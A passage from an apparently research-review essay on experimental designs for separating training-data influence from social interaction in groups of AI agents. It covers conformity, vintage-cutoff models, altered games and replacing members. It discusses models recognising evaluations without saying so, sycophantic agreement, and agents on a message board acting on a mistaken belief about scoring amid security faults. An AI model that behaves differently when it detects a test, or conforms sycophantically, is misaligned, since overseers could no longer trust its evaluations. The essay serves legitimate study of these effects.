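The differences in the last row were not statistically significant, but with only eight talking groups and five solitary ones per scenario, the test could easily have missed a real effect. About three-quarters of the shift occurred without a partner. Comparing the talking copies only with idle ones would have made conversation seem responsible for all of it.

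Zheng and colleagues also argue that agents that have talked to one another no longer count as separate observations, so a run with 1,000 agents counts as one observation, however many posts it produces.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises studies of group behaviour that use only a single model. These studies put a line such as "10 others chose A" into the model's prompt and treat its answer as herd behaviour. This measures the model's tendency to follow a reported majority, which it could have learned from human text.

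Having one model write every part helps test whether agents' private notes and separate instructions make a difference. It can't replace isolating the agents, because later parts still respond to earlier ones.

Anagnou and Salge suggest testing a group that no longer exists by rebuilding a moment from its logs and replaying it with some channels between agents cut. OpenAI could do this with its agents' message board, for example by hiding the mailbox that another agent copied. Outsiders would need access to OpenAI's research model to do the same.

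### An invented two-by-two example

To find out how training and contact combine, an experimenter has to vary both. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes stories about machines that treasure their memories. They form many groups from each model, let members communicate in half of the groups, and count the groups in which refusing to delete old notes becomes the custom.

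| Invented figures | Isolated groups with the custom | Connected groups with the custom | Added by contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme in the training text | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| No theme | 2% | 15% | 13 points |

The theme without contact gives 10%, and contact without the theme gives 15%, so neither alone explains the 60%. If the two effects added up, we would expect 23%: the 2% baseline plus 8 points from the theme and 13 from contact. The other 37 points appear only when agents that have read the stories also talk to one another.

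The share of the custom that came from training therefore depends on whether we add the theme or contact first. The rate rises 58 points in total, from 2% to 60%. Contact accounts for 50 of those points (86%) if we add it second, but only 13 (22%) if we add it first. Its relative effect is slightly larger without the theme, where it multiplies the rate by 7.5 instead of 6.

Such an experiment needs many groups. The margin of error on the 37 points would be about 43 points either way with ten groups in each of the four conditions, and about 14 with 100 groups in each.

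Nobody seems to have published this experiment with language models. The models that Tice and colleagues trained on filtered and supplemented text would be a good starting point, but so far they have only been tested individually, not interacting with each other.

### Repeated runs from different starting points

Flint and colleagues ran each of their naming games 1,000 times with groups of 24 agents. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents tended towards "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents towards "his", although single agents from all four models had nearly identical first preferences. But repeating a game is not always enough to show how a group's history affects the outcome, because large groups that begin the same way may all end the same way.

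In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) varied how groups of 50 agents were initially split between two opinions. They ran 25 groups from each of seven starting splits. One agent at a time saw which opinion each of the others supported and then chose again. The prompt gave the agent no reason to agree with the others.

When groups of Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly split between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, they consistently moved towards self-identification. But when 90% of the agents started in favor of biological sex classification, nearly every group stayed with it. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels settled on renewable energy wherever they started, and on the gender question, the starting point had no lasting effect on Llama 3.1 8B groups. The influence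 of the starting point therefore depended on both the model and the topic.

One formula described almost all of the agents' choices:

P(A) = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here m is the share of the group supporting A minus the share supporting B, β is the pull of the majority, and h is the agent's own bias towards A. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent facing an evenly divided group picks A 60% of the time, but a large group that starts entirely at B settles at about 96% B. If h is 0.3 instead, the agent picks A 77% of the time at an even split, and the same group switches to A. So a group's history can outweigh its agents' bias only if that bias is weak.

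### Models before and after post-training

Some developers release versions of an open model from before and after post-training, so researchers can check which stage a disposition came from. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which models saw several fictional participants give the same wrong answer. The models often abandoned the correct answer they gave when asked alone. Post-training sharply reduced this conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which suggests that the conformity came from human text. Anagnou and Salge call it an *emulated regularity*. People maintain conformity by rewarding and punishing one another, whereas the models reproduce it without having belonged to a group that does this.

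Post-training can also strengthen what a model learned in pretraining. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified components that carry a user's stated opinion into a model's answer. These components existed before post-training, but the ten strongest had more than twice as much effect afterwards. That figure probably exaggerates the change, because the researchers picked those ten for their strength in the finished model. Across the wider set of early components, the increase was closer to a third.

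Post-training also shifts models in different directions depending on the developer. According to *Whose Norms?* (2026), it made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to put personal preferences before cultural norms, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards the norms. A result from one family of models therefore can't be generalized to the others.

Running the comparison on whole groups would be difficult because models with only pretraining do not follow instructions reliably. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) used two such models as coding agents, but only with a different procedure from the one for finished models, so it treats its comparison of the two kinds as descriptive. The pretrained models could do parts of the work but were worse at completing it. A group of such agents might fail to develop a custom just because its members lose track of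 what they are doing.

### Text that ends at a given date

A model can't recall something nobody had written before its training cutoff. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a "vintage" model with 13 billion parameters, trained only on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. Even the answers in its instruction training use only words from historical sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on similar models for Polish, mentions Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

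To check a model's training cutoff, researchers measure the probability it assigns to descriptions of dated events. That probability should fall for events after the cutoff, but *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a classical Chinese model, notes that the fall needs to be compared with a control model's results. Some later events might be hard for any model to predict, whatever its cutoff.

TypewriterLM, a model whose training data ends in 1913, could help settle the dispute over data leakage. If 24 copies of it agreed on a letter in the naming game, they could not be repeating published results, because computer versions of the game date from the 1990s. Their training data might still include David Hume's eighteenth-century account of two men who row a boat together without having promised each other anything.

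Vintage models would be less useful for testing the origins of Crustafarianism. Text from before 1931 doesn't mention chatbots or internet forums, but it includes scripture, stories of prophets and the robots of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* If a group of vintage agents founded a religion, we could rule out recent science fiction as the source but not human culture.

There seem to be no published experiments on groups of vintage models. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used Talkie to study people instead. Its 240 participants talked to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predicted that model's moral judgments. Compared with those who talked to GPT-5.5, participants who talked to Talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral.

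Their conditions for a valid experiment would also apply to groups of agents. The cutoff has to hold for the whole system, which for agents would include prompts and tools. Telling a modern model to forget recent events does not reliably work. Ideally the comparison model would differ only in its cutoff, but Yakura and colleagues say no available model does. Talkie is also worse than leading models at staying coherent in long conversations, so a short naming game would suit it better than a forum.

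When Talkie came out, Willison (2026) hoped its makers would later release its training data too. Developers of the leading commercial models generally keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check whether a theme was in it.

### Games with altered payoffs

Researchers can also alter a familiar game so that the well-known strategy no longer works. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* did this with twelve open models. In its ultimatum game, the players divided 100 points, and a rejected offer normally left both with nothing. In the altered version, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so rejecting any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it.

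Only one model consistently did so, and it was the only one trained for reasoning. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which matches the usual human threshold of about a third. It seems to have reproduced a human habit from its training, even though it lost points by refusing.

Memory and payoffs lead to different answers only for offers between about 30 and 40, and seven of nine models never received such an offer from their own copies. Letting the models play each other would mostly have missed this difference, so the experiment needed a fixed schedule of offers.

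The same study corrected its own account of the naming game. In five models, agents matched in all of the first 20 pairings because they had all received the names in the same order and picked the first one. The matches had looked like recall. When each agent got its own shuffled list, agreement took between 75 and 129 pairings instead of 50, the fewest the study could detect. The groups still settled on the same name as before, so the agents shared a preference for it, but they also had to negotiate, which the common order had hidden.

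Barrie and Törnberg warn that an altered game may still be recognisable. A game with no precedent would be better, but without access to the training data, it is hard to prove that a game has none.

### Probes for recognition of a test

Models' answers about whether they recognised a game predicted none of their behaviour in the twelve-model study. Some researchers therefore look for recognition in a model's internal activity. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) explains how to build a linear probe for this. The researchers record the activity while the model reads prompts from tests and prompts from ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other:

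v = average activity on test prompts − average activity on ordinary prompts

The researchers scale v to length 1 and score new activity x by v · x, which is high when x resembles the activity on tests. They compare the probe with random directions, and with simple rules based on prompt length in case the probe has only learned that test prompts are longer.

Probes in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) could distinguish tests from ordinary use in every model examined. At the best layer, the probe scored a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The distinction was detectable after pretraining alone and became clearer with fine-tuning. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that evaluation awareness also grows with model size, so this problem may get worse as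 models improve.

A model may recognise a test without writing that it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies ten probes to a model made to show this behaviour. Six were trained on moments just before an ordinary model remarked that it was being tested, so the study can check whether they also work on a model that stays silent.

All of this work is on single models. However, Alisch and colleagues used probes to read emotions and character traits from agents in a running group, so probing for recognition in a group should also be feasible. Researchers could then reduce activity along v in every agent and see whether the custom still forms. But a probe that detects exams may not detect the naming game, and the dispute over leakage is about whether agents recognise that particular game.

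### Replacing every member

One test is whether a custom outlasts everyone who started it, because it then can't depend on what those members remember. The groups studied by De Marzo and colleagues passed a version of this test. The agents kept no memory between turns, so each one chose as a newcomer would, seeing only what the others supported. Some groups still kept an opinion that groups running the same model would have moved away from if they had started evenly split. In one run, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The group adopted that opinion and kept it after the 35 agents had left.

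A practice that needs explaining is harder to pass on. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents left their successors a short account of what they had learned. All six models lost knowledge this way, and a chain of eight agents reached the level that one agent had reached after about four lives. A custom could therefore disappear when members are replaced because agents write poor notes, even if the original members had learned it from one another.

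If the custom survives, newcomers may have learned it or may have the same prior. A better test would bring in newcomers that run on a different model, one whose agents never show the custom when kept apart. Vocabulary would be good to track because it normally depends on the model. In simulated networks of agents running on several models, *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) identified an agent's model from its wording with 92% accuracy and its persona with 33%. The persona figure was still 14 times chance, so prompts also affected wording. If newcomers adopted the older members' words against their own model's habits, that would be strong evidence of learning.

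Anagnou and Salge propose keeping a group's members but removing their means of rewarding and punishing one another. If the group's custom then collapses, enforcement was sustaining it. They advise measuring what agents do rather than what they say, since an agent may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again.

### Swapping the narration

The agents on OpenAI's message board described what they were doing in dramatic terms, and it is unclear whether this affected their behaviour. Rao proposes changing an agent's narration while keeping everything else as similar as possible. If the agent then opens different files, uses different tools or coordinates differently, the narration was contributing to its behaviour. If it behaves much the same with a plain phrase such as "working on it", the narration had little effect.

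A third possibility, which Rao takes from Isaac Asimov's story "Reason", is that a belief can be false and still guide real work. In the story, a robot called Cutie runs a power station perfectly while believing that it serves a divine Master. The OpenAI agents' mistaken belief about scoring also guided real work.

Rao suggests removing social vocabulary while preserving factual communication. For example, "your sacrifice saves hundreds" could become "this run will probably fail, and its result will help hundreds of others". Replacing the whole passage with "working on it" would also remove facts, so any change in behaviour could come from their absence. If fewer agents volunteered after reading the plain version, the language of sacrifice had influenced them. That language could have come from training data, as the mirror objection holds, but the agents' use of it would still have changed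 what the group did.

Rao suggests other variations, such as describing the other agents as competitors, or keeping a shared memory but removing direct messages. The simplest is to fix the security faults, give a large population of agents a safe shared store and hard individual tasks, and see whether they organise again. Rao reports no results for these proposals.

### How analysts choose their cases

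Striking examples are easy to find in large records. If one item in a thousand looked like loyalty by chance, the 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's board would include about 70 quotable cases. AI analysts can make this problem worse, and Wijk and colleagues feared that theirs had.

Analysts can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what would count as a custom and then reading a random sample, including the mailboxes that nobody copied. But a plan made in advance can still omit a necessary control. The plan for the twelve-model study was made public about three hours before the first run, but its author thought of shuffling the names only after reading the transcripts.
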